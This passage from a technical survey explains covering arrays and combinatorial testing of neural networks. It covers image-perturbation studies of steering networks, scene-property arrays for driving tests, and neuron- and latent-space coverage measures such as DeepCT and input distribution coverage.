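The same pattern appears at higher strength in NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)*, which lists arrays that a version of IPOG actually generated by 2008 for strength 4 and six levels:

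| Families | Rows | Added by doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,713 | |
| 20 | 6,015 | 2,302 |
| 40 | 8,550 | 2,535 |
| 80 | 11,203 | 2,653 |
| 160 | 13,908 | 2,705 |

Constructed arrays are sometimes larger than the size the random argument guarantees. Sarkar and Colbourn found this to be true of the smallest arrays with an efficient construction for three levels, strength 6 and 53 or more families. For 54 families, the smallest known array had 17,197 rows, but their two-stage argument guarantees that one with 13,162 exists. However, few perturbation tests will need strength 6 on 54 families.

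The number of levels is usually the easiest thing for a tester to change, but the number of rows does not rise smoothly with it. *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables* (Grömping, 2026) describes a classical construction that reaches the minimum of $v^2$ rows for up to $v + 1$ families when the number of levels, $v$, is a prime or a power of a prime. Three is prime, which is why nine rows were enough for the four families of the driving example. Six is not a prime power, and according to *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019), the exact minimum at six levels is 37 rows for four families and 39 for five. A tester with six families and six levels who drops one severity, leaving five levels, needs 25 rows instead of at least 39.

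The same paper gives the exact minimum number of rows when each family has three levels. Adding a fifth family to the driving example would raise the minimum from 9 rows to 11. Ten families would need 14 rows, out of 59,049 possible configurations.

Families need not all have the same number of levels. The minimum number of rows is then the product of the t largest level counts, as Colbourn points out, so one family with six levels and nine that are either on or off could need as few as 12 rows to cover all pairs. Using fine severity steps only for the family that matters most needs far fewer tests than using them for every family.

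A tester who cannot run enough tests for full coverage can also weaken the requirement. Colbourn and colleagues study arrays in which each combination needs only a row that matches it in all but r places. With r = 1 and strength 3, ten families at six levels need at most 28 rows instead of 393. But the closest row to night, heavy rain and strong blur could have no blur at all.

Testers also cannot always download an array of the best known size. The most complete list of these sizes, which Charles Colbourn maintained for many years, covers up to 25 levels and strength 6 but does not include the arrays. Grömping reports that it was discontinued in 2025, although copies survive. Grömping's *Towards Accessibility of Covering Arrays for Practitioners of Combinatorial Testing* points out that the arrays in NIST's library are often considerably larger than the best known. The difference is modest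 for ten families at six levels and strength 4, where NIST's array has 3,713 rows and the best known has 3,287. In an extreme case with 1,051 three-level factors, a mathematical construction gives 1,051 rows, while the only search tool that finished in reasonable time gave 30,777.

### On–off families

Pairwise coverage of families with two levels, absent and present, is the one case with an exact formula for any number of families. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, restate the result, which dates from 1973: N tests are enough for k families exactly when

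$$k \le \binom{N-1}{\lceil N/2\rceil}$$

where ⌈N/2⌉ is N/2 rounded up. Six tests therefore cover ten families, since $\binom{5}{3} = 10$, and ten tests cover 126. The formula assumes that any two families can occur together, and forbidden pairs make the problem much harder.

The six-test array for families A to J shows why so few tests are enough:

| Test | Families applied |
|---|---|
| 1 | all ten |
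| 2 | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | A, E, F, G |
| 4 | B, E, H, I |
| 5 | C, F, H, J |
| 6 | D, G, I, J |

Every family is on in test 1 and in exactly two of the other five tests, and no two families have the same two. There are ten ways to choose two tests out of five, so these tests can cover up to ten families. Any two families are both on in test 1. Each is on in some test where the other is off, because their pairs of tests differ. Together they are on in at most four of the other five tests, so both are off in at least one.

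Test 1 applies all ten corruptions at once, which may make the image unrecognisable. Swapping on and off in all ten columns turns test 1 into the clean image, but each of the other five tests then applies six families instead of four. The average stays at five families per test whichever columns are swapped, because every family in this array is on in half the tests.

No general formula exists for strength 3, but the slicing argument used above can settle small cases. Covering all pairs among nine on–off families takes six tests, so covering all triples among ten takes at least 2 × 6 = 12. Colbourn and colleagues list an array of that size, one test fewer than the 13 in the NIST handbook's example. Progress beyond such cases depends on heavy computation, like Hiess and Kampel's 512-day calculation.

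### From rows to inferences

A row is usually one test in ordinary software, but for a neural network it is a condition that the tester applies to many inputs. Each input requires one inference, or run of the network. With 1,000 photographs, the 51-row array takes 51,000 inferences, the 1,176 configurations of order 2 or less take about 1.2 million, and the full space takes 60 billion.

Testing every combination takes many inferences even with few families and levels. Arif and colleagues ran all 216 configurations of three families at six levels, which meant 2,160,000 inferences on a test set of 10,000 images. On one of their five benchmarks, the full run took about 47 hours. Preparing the perturbed inputs also takes time. Running the network took most of the time on three of the benchmarks, but on another, preparing the inputs took 77 times as long as running the network on them. A tester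 comparing several networks can prepare those inputs once and reuse them.

How many inputs a row needs depends on how precise its robustness score has to be. If the m inputs are a random sample of those the network will meet, and r is the true score, the standard error of the measured score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{m}}$$

About 95% of measured scores fall within two standard errors of the true score. For a true score of 0.87, the standard error is 0.034 with 100 photographs, 0.011 with 1,000 and 0.0034 with 10,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many inferences.

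The two-standard-error rule relies on an approximation that fails for scores very close to 0 or 1. Arif and colleagues require the number of inputs, m, to exceed nine times the larger of r/(1 − r) and (1 − r)/r, where r is the score. A score of 0.87 requires at least 61 inputs, and a score of 0.99 requires nearly 900.

Arif and colleagues also save inferences by stopping early. Their program runs inputs in batches of 100 and stops testing a configuration once the scores of recent batches differ by less than 0.005. Scores for batches of 100 can differ only in steps of 0.01, so the rule as published is met only when successive batches have exactly the same number of correct answers. This is most likely to happen early when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. The rule reduced the work on four of the five benchmarks, and they found the resulting estimates good enough for their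 purposes. Still, a score of 0.87 from a configuration stopped after 500 inputs would have a standard error of 0.015.

### Every row on every input, or rows spread over inputs

A tester with a fixed budget can run every row on every input, or give different rows to different inputs. The driving example, with 1,000 photographs, shows what the tester gains from each choice. The standard errors assume a true score of 0.87.

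| Plan | Inferences | Configurations scored | Standard error of each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 81 configurations on every photograph | 81,000 | 81 | 0.011 |
| The same nine rows on every photograph | 9,000 | 9 | 0.011 |
| Nine relabelled arrays, each on a ninth of the photographs | 9,000 | 81 | 0.032 |
| One of the nine rows per photograph | 1,000 | 9 | 0.032 |

The middle two plans require the same number of tests. Running the same nine rows on every photograph gives precise scores for nine configurations and no scores for the other 72. Night with heavy rain, for instance, always appears with mild blur and no noise, so the tester cannot say whether the network copes with night and heavy rain in general. With the relabelled arrays from the previous section, that pair is still tested once on each of the 1,000 photographs, but the blur and noise vary between photographs so that all nine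 combinations are covered. The tester can then give the average score for night with heavy rain across those combinations, with a standard error of about 0.011. The standard error for any single configuration is three times as large.

Both plans test every photograph on every pair of levels. The plan with the fewest tests runs each photograph under only one configuration, so the tester doesn't learn which pairs would break the network on that photograph. It still gives a reasonable estimate of the average score over the nine configurations, again with a standard error of about 0.011, and a chance of noticing a very bad one. A configuration with a true score of 0.3 would fail on about 78 of its 111 photographs, which would be obvious, but a drop from 0.87 to 0.82 could easily go unnoticed.

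Using the same photographs for every row also makes comparisons between rows more precise, because hard photographs lower both scores and their effect largely cancels in the difference. Suppose the network gets 930 of 1,000 photographs right in heavy rain by day and 870 right in the same rain at night. If the two scores came from separate samples of photographs, the standard error of the 0.06 difference would be 0.013. It would fall to 0.0075 if both scores came from the same photographs and every photograph the network got right at night was also one it got right by day.

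Spreading also makes the worst score less reliable. With 81 scores and a standard error of 0.032 each, a network whose true score is 0.87 everywhere could easily show a lowest score near 0.80 by chance. The tester should rerun the worst configurations on fresh photographs before reporting them.

If a network makes no errors on 111 photographs under some configuration, its true failure rate there could still be as high as 2.7% (at 95% confidence). After 1,000 photographs without an error, the limit is 0.3%. The covering array guarantees that the tests include the pair, but the number of inputs determines how rare a failure the tests can detect.

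### When the order of application matters

If the tester treats the order of application as part of the test, a configuration that applies j families becomes j! tests, one for each order. Arif and colleagues give the count for three families at six levels. The 216 configurations consist of one clean input, 15 of order 1, 75 of order 2 and 125 of order 3, so the number of ordered tests is

$$1 + 15 + 2!\times 75 + 3!\times 125 = 916$$

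The factorial number of orderings increases the test count most when many perturbations are combined. For ten families at six levels, counting each ordering separately increases the full space from 60 million configurations to about 43 trillion ordered tests. With at most two perturbations, the count only increases from 1,176 to 2,301.

A pairwise array can cover both orders of every pair of levels if the tester runs each row twice, once with the families applied in a fixed order and once in the reverse order. This doubles the number of tests from 51 to 102. At strength 3, two runs per row are not enough, because three perturbations have six possible orders and these runs cover only two.

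## Covering arrays applied to image transformations and driving scenes

In 2021, Chandrasekaran and colleagues built pairwise covering arrays from ordinary image edits and used them to test three networks that predict a car's steering angle from camera images. As far as they knew, nobody had done this before. The networks, called Autumn, Chauffeur and Rambo, were among the five top-ranked entries available from a contest held by Udacity, an online education company. Steering angles in the contest data range from −1 (25 degrees left) to +1 (25 degrees right), so a difference of 0.1 is 2.5 degrees.

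For seed images, they sorted the contest's 5,614 test images by steering angle into 20 groups and picked one at random from each. The group for the sharpest left turns was empty, which left 19 seeds. They took seven perturbation families from *DeepTest* and gave each one ten levels:

| Family | Levels |
|---|---|
| Blur | ten variants of four blurring methods |
| Brightness | raised by 10 to 100 |
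| Contrast | multiplied by 1.2 to 3.0 |
| Rotation | 3 to 30 degrees |
| Scale | 1.5 to 6.0 |
| Horizontal shear | 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Translation | (10, 10) to (100, 100) |

With "not applied" as an eleventh level, these seven families have about 19.5 million configurations per seed. None of them is a weather condition, and some of the stronger edits could change the correct steering angle.

### Filtering out edits that fail alone

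To deal with such edits, the researchers kept, for each seed, only those of the 70 that moved the predicted angle by at most 0.1 in all three networks when applied alone. For one seed, a sharp left turn, 57 edits passed for Rambo, 48 for Chauffeur and 33 for Autumn, but only 28 passed for all three. Across the 19 seeds, the number of edits kept ranged from 16 to 50.

Blur was the mildest family, and all ten of its variants passed for 18 seeds. Rotations of 24 and 27 degrees and shears of 0.4 to 0.6 failed for every seed. The paper does not list the 30-degree rotation or the stronger shears among the edits that always failed, so here too a higher level was apparently not always harder.

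The filter is meant to remove invalid images. Chandrasekaran's group give the example of darkening a photograph by 80%, which may leave a midday scene usable but can turn a winter sunset completely black. However, the filter relies on the networks' outputs, and no person checks the images. For the sharp left turn, Autumn's steering angle changed too much under 37 of the 70 single edits. Some of those images may have been unfit for testing, and others may have been clear images that Autumn got wrong, but the filter discards them all. It also removes an edit from Rambo's tests when only Autumn failed on it, because all three networks are given the same tests.

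They then used NIST's ACTS tool to generate a pairwise array from the surviving edits of each seed. Fifteen of the 19 arrays had between 110 and 126 tests, and the other four had 102, 55, 55 and 33, for a total of 2,046. Many of these sizes are multiples of 11 (121 is 11 × 11, 55 is 11 × 5), which suggests that "not applied" was an eleventh level. Each test applied its edits in a fixed order, from blur to translation. The researchers also tried other orders, which made little difference to the predictions.

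### Two ways to count a failure

The main test oracle compares each network's angle on a test with its angle on the seed. The researchers used failure thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 (2.5, 5 and 7.5 degrees). In their main example, an array of 121 tests for one seed produced 29 failures in Autumn and 95 in Chauffeur, but they do not say which threshold they used.

Rambo did much better than Chauffeur and Autumn. At a threshold of 0.1, it passed every test on eight of the 19 seeds, while Chauffeur failed more than half its tests on seven seeds and Autumn on six. On one seed, Rambo passed 96% of the tests and Chauffeur 16%. At 0.2, Rambo passed every test on 16 seeds, but the other two still failed more than a quarter of their tests on some seeds.

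Combined edits might change the correct angle even if each edit alone does not. For that case the researchers used another oracle, which runs all three networks on the same image and counts a failure if their highest and lowest predictions differ by more than the threshold. Adding up their results over all 19 seeds gives:

| Threshold | Tests with a failure | Share of all 2,046 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (2.5°) | 1,732 | 85% |
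| 0.2 (5°) | 1,186 | 58% |
| 0.3 (7.5°) | 662 | 32% |

These figures overstate the effect of the edits because the networks can disagree even on unedited images. On the unedited sharp left turn, Autumn predicted −0.83, Chauffeur −0.76 and Rambo −0.62. This spread of 0.21 already counts as a failure at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2. For this seed, only the result at 0.3 (69 failures in 121 tests) is useful for judging the edits, and even there part of the spread comes from the original disagreement.

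### What the failures show about combinations

Because of the filter, every failure in the self-comparison comes from combining edits, so a benchmark that applies one edit at a time would have missed them all.

Pairs of edits did not necessarily cause the failures. The array guarantees that every pair appears, but one test can apply up to seven edits at once. If each family's levels appeared about equally often, the tests for the sharp left turn applied roughly three to five edits on average. To find out how many edits were necessary for a failure, the researchers would have had to rerun failing tests with some edits removed, and they did not report doing so.

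A failure does not necessarily mean that the edits interact, since small separate effects can add up. Two edits that each move the angle by 0.09 in the same direction would together fail at a threshold of 0.1. Higher thresholds are more informative because no surviving edit moves the angle by more than 0.1 alone. If the effects only add up, two edits can move it by at most 0.2, and three by at most 0.3. A failure at 0.3 therefore requires either an interaction or at least four edits that move the angle in the same direction. Autumn and Chauffeur still had failures at 0.3 on some seeds.

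Chandrasekaran's group see the results as initial support for their hypothesis that combinations of a few edits trigger errors. The evidence that only a few edits are involved is weak, for the reasons above. The group also did not compare their method with random testing. Since 95 of 121 tests failed, a few randomly chosen combinations would very likely have found failures too, so the result cannot show that covering every pair was worthwhile.

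A short follow-up from the same year, *Evaluation of T-Way Testing of DNNs in Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, compared the arrays with *DeepTest*. It measured neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate, and did not count failures. The researchers excluded the most natural comparison, *DeepTest*'s greedy search for combined edits that activate new neurons, because it can produce invalid images. They instead used a simpler *DeepTest* method, which apparently applies the surviving edits one at a time. Since the arrays had more tests, the researchers drew random subsets of them to match the size of the *DeepTest* sets.

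The subsets activated more neurons than the *DeepTest* images on 18 of 19 seeds for Rambo and on all 19 for Chauffeur, three of them by a small margin. This suggests that combined edits activate more neurons than single ones. But a random subset of a covering array no longer covers every pair, so the comparison does not show whether an array is a good way to choose the combinations. The researchers again left the comparison with random testing to future work.

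Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker (2022) combined families of image edits without using covering arrays. In *Testing Deep Learning Models*, they tested classifiers of handwritten digits on rotation alone, then added shifting, shearing and zooming one at a time. They also varied whether the network had been trained on edited images, which the steering study did not consider.

### Arrays that describe the scene

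A covering array can also list properties of the scene in front of the camera. At Bosch, a car-parts company, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues used arrays in this way to decide which images a test set should contain (*Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, 2020). Their example, a child crossing the road in front of a car at a junction, has ten factors. One row of the array reads: day, no fog, dry road, cloudy sky, no rain, no reflections on the road, shadows, a child, walking, high contrast between the pedestrian and the background. Someone must then render that scene in a simulator or photograph one like it.

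The ten factors have 11,520 combinations. The group assumed that a wet or icy road always reflects, which rules out 2,304 combinations and leaves 9,216. Microsoft's PICT tool covered all 321 remaining pairs of values with 21 tests. The minimum is 20, because each of the five road surfaces must be tested at each of the four times of day. Covering all triples took 73 tests, and covering all six-way combinations (strength 6) took 1,224.

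They compared this with random selection, as a stand-in for driving around and collecting whatever turns up. Over 100 repetitions, 21 random tests missed about 28 pairs on average, and 50 tests missed about three. With 100 tests, random selection usually covered every pair. So random selection needs roughly five times as many images to cover the pairs in a small model like this one, which matters more if each image requires a test drive than if images are easy to produce.

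Test plans also change during development, and covering arrays adapt well to such changes. Bosch's larger model of roads and lanes has 15 factors and 1.8 trillion combinations, and 420 tests cover its pairs of values. Adding road friction as a sixteenth factor with four values quadrupled the number of combinations, but a new array still needed only 420 tests. Keeping the old tests, which all had normal friction, would require adding 63 more. If friction had varied at random in the old tests, they would usually have covered the new pairs already.

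Gladisch and colleagues also measured the pairwise coverage of two datasets of street photographs. Neither dataset came with descriptions of the weather or time of day, so the researchers used the kinds of object in each picture as factors, each either present or absent. In Cityscapes, 34 kinds of object give 2,244 pairs of values. The 2,307 training pictures they analysed contained 89.8% of these pairs, and the 464 validation pictures contained 82.9%. A larger dataset from Audi, with 10,557 pictures and 38 kinds of object, contained 96.4% of its possible pairs.

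Missing coverage of this sort is not always a real gap. In the Cityscapes training images, three of the 34 labels never change. The label for the camera car, for example, is present in every image. These three labels account for 195 of the about 229 missing pairs. Collecting more images from the same car would not cover those pairs, and few of them seem likely to matter for safety. The study ran no network on these images, so it gives no evidence on whether sets with higher coverage expose more errors.

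### An array first, then a search

Some properties of a driving scene, such as speed and position, vary continuously, and a covering array can include only a few chosen values of each. In *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) therefore ran the tests in a covering array first and then searched between its values. Their system, Sim-ATAV, simulates a whole car. A network called SqueezeDet detects cars and pedestrians in the simulated camera images, and a simple controller brakes or steers away when it predicts a collision.

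The scene is a one-way street where a pedestrian steps out between parked cars. Thirteen factors are discrete: the colours and models of five cars, the colours of the pedestrian's shirt and trousers, and whether there is fog. Three are continuous: the starting position of the test car, the position of one other car, and the pedestrian's speed. With four values for each continuous factor, there are 31.25 billion combinations. A pairwise array of 47 simulations covers all 2,562 pairs of values.

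Collisions were easy to find in this scene, so Tuncali's group looked for borderline cases, in which the car barely hits or barely misses something. After the 47 array tests, they took the row closest to the borderline, kept its discrete values, and varied only the three continuous ones. After 50 simulations, they moved on to the next-closest row if any budget remained. One version of the search picked the continuous values at random, and the other used simulated annealing, which makes random changes and mostly keeps those that bring the result closer to the borderline.

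Each method was run 20 times, with 200 simulations per run. On average, a covering array followed by simulated annealing came closest to the borderline, an array followed by random search came second, and purely random search over all 16 factors came last. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the array, because the purely random search never explored further around its promising cases. A fairer comparison would have included a method that started with 47 random scenes and then searched around the best of them.

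Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019) used a mixed-strength covering array in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*. It covered all triples among the four factors they considered most critical (the car's speed and lateral position, the pedestrian's speed, and the model of a parked car) and all pairs of the rest. The 195 simulations took 2 hours and 10 minutes, or about 40 seconds each. They then allowed up to 300 more simulations for each of three requirements, starting from array tests that had narrowly passed.

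| Requirement | Violations in the 195 array tests | More found by search |
|---|---|---|
| The car does not collide with anything | 67 | 5 |
| The camera system detects visible objects in time | 65 | 8 |
| No collision follows soon after a sensing error | 67 | 12 |

The array found most of the violations, but the search had to make cases fail that had already passed, which is harder. About a third of the tests failed, but this share can't be used to estimate how often the car would crash on real roads, because the group chose speeds and colours that would be difficult for it.

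The 2019 paper also gives a small but clear example of errors that depend on several properties at once. SqueezeDet detected both a blue car and a pedestrian in blue trousers. When the car and trousers were both white, it missed the car. With a different model of white car, it detected the car but missed the pedestrian. No rule such as "the network misses white cars" fits these results. Four hand-picked images cannot show how common such errors are, but these errors are closer than a gradual loss of accuracy to the faults that covering arrays are designed to find.

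### Image edits and scene properties

An array of image edits and an array of scene properties have the same form but test different things. An edited image keeps the correct answer of its seed image, but a new scene has no seed, so the tester needs another source for the correct answer. This is easy in a simulator, which records where every object is, and a rule such as "no collision" can be checked without labels. Someone has to label new photographs.

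Scene properties often have no level 0 either, since a car must have some colour and a road some surface. A tester can pick a reference scene and change one property at a time, but the resulting tests depend on the reference chosen. Therefore, neither the filter from the steering study nor the order of a configuration has a direct equivalent.

Scene properties also depend on each other, as with the reflections on Bosch's wet roads. An editing program can add rain streaks to a photograph of a dry road in bright sunshine without changing anything else. The image contains rain but no wet-road reflections, so a network that has problems with reflections would pass the test.

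Applying a row of edits to a given seed produces one specific image, but a row of scene properties can describe many. For example, "night, rain, a child" does not specify where the child stands or what is behind them, and the network may pass the test with one such image and fail with another. Covering every pair of scene properties once is therefore a weaker guarantee than covering every pair of edits once on a fixed seed. Gladisch and colleagues accept that one row may need many images, especially for training.

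When a test covers a whole car, the network can make a mistake with no visible consequence. In one of Sim-ATAV's array tests, SqueezeDet failed to detect a white car ahead, but the test car steered around it and the test passed. The search then changed the continuous values and kept the rest, and the same kind of mistake led to a rear-end collision. A tester who checked the array tests only for collisions would have concluded that this combination was safe.

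The definition of a factor matters in both settings. Wan and Wang point this out for tests that perturb an image and a written question together. Suppose there are five kinds of image change and five kinds of text change, each at two levels. If each pairing of kind and level is a single value, there are two factors, image change and text change, with ten values each, and pairwise coverage requires all 100 combinations. If kind and level are separate factors, there are four factors and 25 tests can be enough. But the smaller array no longer guarantees a test that combines strong blur with severe misspelling, because that is now a combination of four values.

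The number of factors in a real accident also depends on how the accident is described. In a set of slides, NIST (2023) counted a failure involving a bright sky as a two-factor combination. This appears to be the fatal crash that NIST's web page now attributes to four factors. Whether a pairwise array would have included that situation depends on which description the tester started from.

### Industrial and official use

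Engineers at Toyota, Bosch and the Austrian automotive firm AVL have contributed to research on covering arrays for driving. AVL's work includes *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing* (Klück, Li and colleagues, 2023), one of the later studies to compare arrays with other ways of choosing tests. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls combinatorial testing a "cornerstone technique" for turning general descriptions of traffic situations into concrete test cases. In the workflow it describes, an array picks a range for each parameter, then random sampling picks exact values within that range, often weighted by how common they are on real roads.

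Two proposals use coverage of combinations to judge whether a driving system has had enough testing. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines a minimum set of scenarios that combines tests at the edges of safety-relevant ranges, such as the range of road friction, with a covering array of strength 2 or 3 over the most influential factors. *WM-Cov* (2026) scores a set of simulated drives by a weighted average of the share of categories and the share of selected category pairs that the drives contain. Some of these categories are outcomes, such as the type of failure, so a tester cannot plan them in advance with an array and learns the coverage only after running the simulations.

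There has been less progress in identifying which combination caused a failure, the step missing from the steering study. *Applying CT-FLA for AEB Function Testing* (2023) used combinatorial methods to narrow down which settings led to crashes in simulated tests of an emergency braking function, and reported encouraging first results. Lanus and Freeman (2025) wrote in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* that they knew of no case where such methods had been applied to AI-enabled systems.

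Lanus and Freeman's own work, partly funded by the US Defense Department's office for operational testing, includes a way to choose the factors. For each combination of properties, they train a network on data without it, then compare the network's results on test images with and without that combination. For a network that finds aircraft in satellite images, the resolution, type of landscape and hour of day affected both the share of aircraft it found and the share of its detections that were correct. The season affected only the share it found, and the camera's maximum angle from the vertical affected neither, so a tester could drop the camera angle from the array. The method takes a lot of computation because it requires training a new network from scratch for every combination examined.

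Lanus's university, Virginia Tech, runs a project with NIST to teach these methods to people who test AI systems. According to NIST's web page *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (updated July 2025), staff from the Defense Department's testing office, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission attended the project's first workshop in 2024, and a short course for defence testers followed in 2025.

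The international vehicle safety standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when no part of a vehicle has broken down. Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues note that it requires scenario-based testing of automated driving systems but gives no practical way to do this effectively and efficiently. They propose generating scenarios combinatorially and then sampling the exact parameter values within each one.

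## The case for measuring coverage in neurons, learned features or data

A covering array covers only the conditions the tester has listed. If nobody lists low sun as a family, an array can reach full coverage without a single test in low sun, and its score will not show the omission. Some researchers have therefore measured coverage of things that do not depend on a tester's list, such as the on–off patterns of the network's neurons or features that a second network learns from the training images. Others keep the named conditions but count which combinations occur in existing datasets. Nearly all of this work dates from 2017 to 2024, and most of its experiments used networks far smaller than current models.

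### Combinations of neurons

A neuron outputs one number, and testers count it as active if that number is above a threshold. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons that a set of tests activates, and *DeepTest* also uses it. The idea comes from code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Code coverage is of little use for testing a network, because every input passes through the same code. Neuron coverage can stay well below 100% even with many inputs. The 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three digit classifiers.

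Neuron coverage considers each neuron alone. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems*, and Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2019), in *DeepCT*, instead treated the neurons of a layer as on–off factors and counted their combinations, because the neurons of one layer jointly determine what happens in the next. Any t neurons have $2^t$ on–off patterns. Sparse coverage is the share of groups of t neurons for which the tests produce every pattern. Dense coverage counts single patterns instead of whole groups. For a layer of n neurons it is

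$$\text{dense coverage} = \frac{\text{patterns that the tests produce, summed over all groups of } t}{2^t\binom{n}{t}}$$

A third criterion, (p, t)-completeness, is the share of groups for which the tests produce at least a fraction p of the patterns.

Their worked example has four neurons and four test inputs, with 1 for on and 0 for off:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
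| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Neurons 1 and 3 always match, and so do neurons 2 and 4. Each of these pairs shows only two of its four patterns, while the other four pairs show all four. Pairwise sparse coverage is therefore 4/6, or 67%, and dense coverage is 20/24, or 83%. The (0.5, 2)-completeness is 100%, since every pair shows at least half its patterns.

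Two more inputs would close the gap, one that turns on only neurons 1 and 2 and one that turns on only neurons 3 and 4. With perturbation families, the tester could just run those two rows, but with neurons the tester has to find an image that produces each pattern, and such an image may not exist. *DeepCT* uses a solver that looks for the smallest change to a seed image that produces a chosen pattern, with size measured as the largest change to any one pixel.

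### How *DeepCT* compared with random testing

Ma and colleagues tested two digit classifiers, with three and five hidden layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters each. They took 1,000 images that the networks classified correctly and made 10,000 random variants of each, changing every pixel by up to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The random variants caused an error in at least one network for 266 of the images. The researchers set those images aside and drew 50 from the remaining 734. These are the average results per image:

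| Network | Tests | Number of tests | Sparse coverage | Dense coverage | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers | random | 10,000 | 2.3% | 35.0% | 0% |
| Three layers | *DeepCT*, layer 1 | 4,073 | 60.3% | 81.6% | 0.3% |
| Three layers | *DeepCT*, layers 1–2 | 6,768 | 76.9% | 92.0% | 2.2% |
| Three layers | *DeepCT*, layers 1–3 | 8,032 | 93.6% | 98.2% | 9.9% |
| Five layers | random | 10,000 | 1.2% | 32.6% | 0% |
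| Five layers | *DeepCT*, layers 1–5 | 13,351 | 97.8% | 99.2% | 10.0% |

*DeepCT* found errors for all 50 images on both networks, so these images were less safe than 10,000 random tests had suggested.

The comparison is weaker evidence about coverage, because random testing was bound to score zero once the researchers had removed every image on which it succeeded. The two methods also differ in how they change pixels, as well as in their targets. Random changes to hundreds of pixels largely cancel out before they affect a neuron, whereas the solver moves all the pixels towards one pattern. A fairer test of coverage would have given the same solver randomly chosen patterns.

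The averages also suggest that the location of the neurons mattered more than the number of pairs covered. In the three-layer network, the last 1,264 tests, which targeted the third layer, produced roughly 650 of the 800 or so errors. Covering thousands of patterns in the first layer produced about a dozen. Forcing neurons near the output into unusual states often changes the answer. Ma and colleagues note that some layers may be worth covering more intensively than others.

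Scale is also a problem, as they acknowledge. The three-layer network has 18,112 pairwise patterns. A single layer of 4,096 neurons would have 33.5 million, and the solver would need to search for an image that produces each pattern not covered by earlier tests.

### Does neuron coverage track failures?

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the assumption that tests with higher neuron coverage find more errors. They started from two standard attack methods, which search for small pixel changes that make a network fail, and added a term that rewards activating more neurons. They generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks. For each network, attack method and activation threshold, they calculated the correlation between a suite's neuron coverage and the share of its images that made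 the network fail.

Only two of the 64 correlations were strong and positive, and 33 were negative. In 44 of 64 results, higher coverage came with less natural images. The attacks succeeded on 65% of images on average when the added term had no weight, and on 35% at the highest weight.

More than half of the correlations are weak, and in seven of the eight combinations of attack and threshold, the average over the networks is within 0.1 of zero. The results therefore fit "no consistent relation" better than "more coverage is worse". Part of the fall from 65% to 35% can be explained by the added term competing with the attack's objective. This is a good reason not to generate tests by maximising neuron coverage, but it is weaker evidence against using neuron coverage to compare existing test sets.

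Neuron coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. The same unaltered images activated 86% of neurons on average at a threshold of 0 but only 1% at a threshold of 0.75, so a coverage figure means little unless the tester also reports the threshold.

*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) had already reported the finding stated in its title. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, add that unrealistic inputs inflate neuron coverage, so a tester can raise the score with images the network will never receive in use.

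Defenders have several replies. Harel-Canada's group say they found a lack of correlation and do not claim that neuron coverage is useless. Their experiments also measured single neurons, so they do not directly refute *DeepCT*'s use of neuron combinations. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, accept the criticism of existing criteria and propose measuring the distribution of a whole layer's outputs instead. But none of these replies shows that covering neuron combinations finds more errors for the same testing effort. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, reviewed 89 papers and still listed the link between coverage of a network's internals and the goals of testing as an open problem. The next section covers *TESTNAV*, which includes a recent trial of using neuron coverage to guide the search.

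### Features that a second network learns

Testers can also measure coverage of the inputs without first naming their features. The usual tool is a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained on the same images as the network under test. Its encoder compresses each image into a few numbers, the image's coordinates in a "latent space", and its decoder turns such numbers back into an image. Training pushes the distribution of each number towards a bell curve centred on zero. For simple drawn shapes, one number may correspond to size and another to rotation, but for photographs a number often corresponds to nothing that a person could name.

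*Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) proposed dividing the range of each latent number into equally probable sections and requiring a test for every combination of sections across all the numbers. On several of the datasets that Dola and colleagues later used, that would mean about $10^{81}$ combinations. Their own measure, input distribution coverage, requires only the t-way combinations. It scores an existing test set in five steps:

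1. A separate detector rejects images that do not resemble the training data.
2. The encoder turns each remaining image into latent numbers. The method ignores any number that hardly varies between images.
3. The method rejects an image if its point in latent space is too close to the centre or too far from it.
4. It replaces each latent number with the interval that contains it. All intervals are equally probable.
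5. It counts the t-way combinations of intervals in the test set and divides by the number that are possible.

Step 3 depends on a "target density" that the tester chooses. When several independent numbers each follow a bell curve, most points lie in a shell at a moderate distance from the centre. A target density of 0.9999 selects the thinnest shell that contains 99.99% of the probability. With five latent numbers, that shell runs from 0.25 to 5.22 from the centre. Some combinations of intervals lie wholly outside the chosen shell, so step 5 leaves them out of the total. This is an advantage over *DeepCT*, which cannot count the neuron patterns that realistic images could produce.

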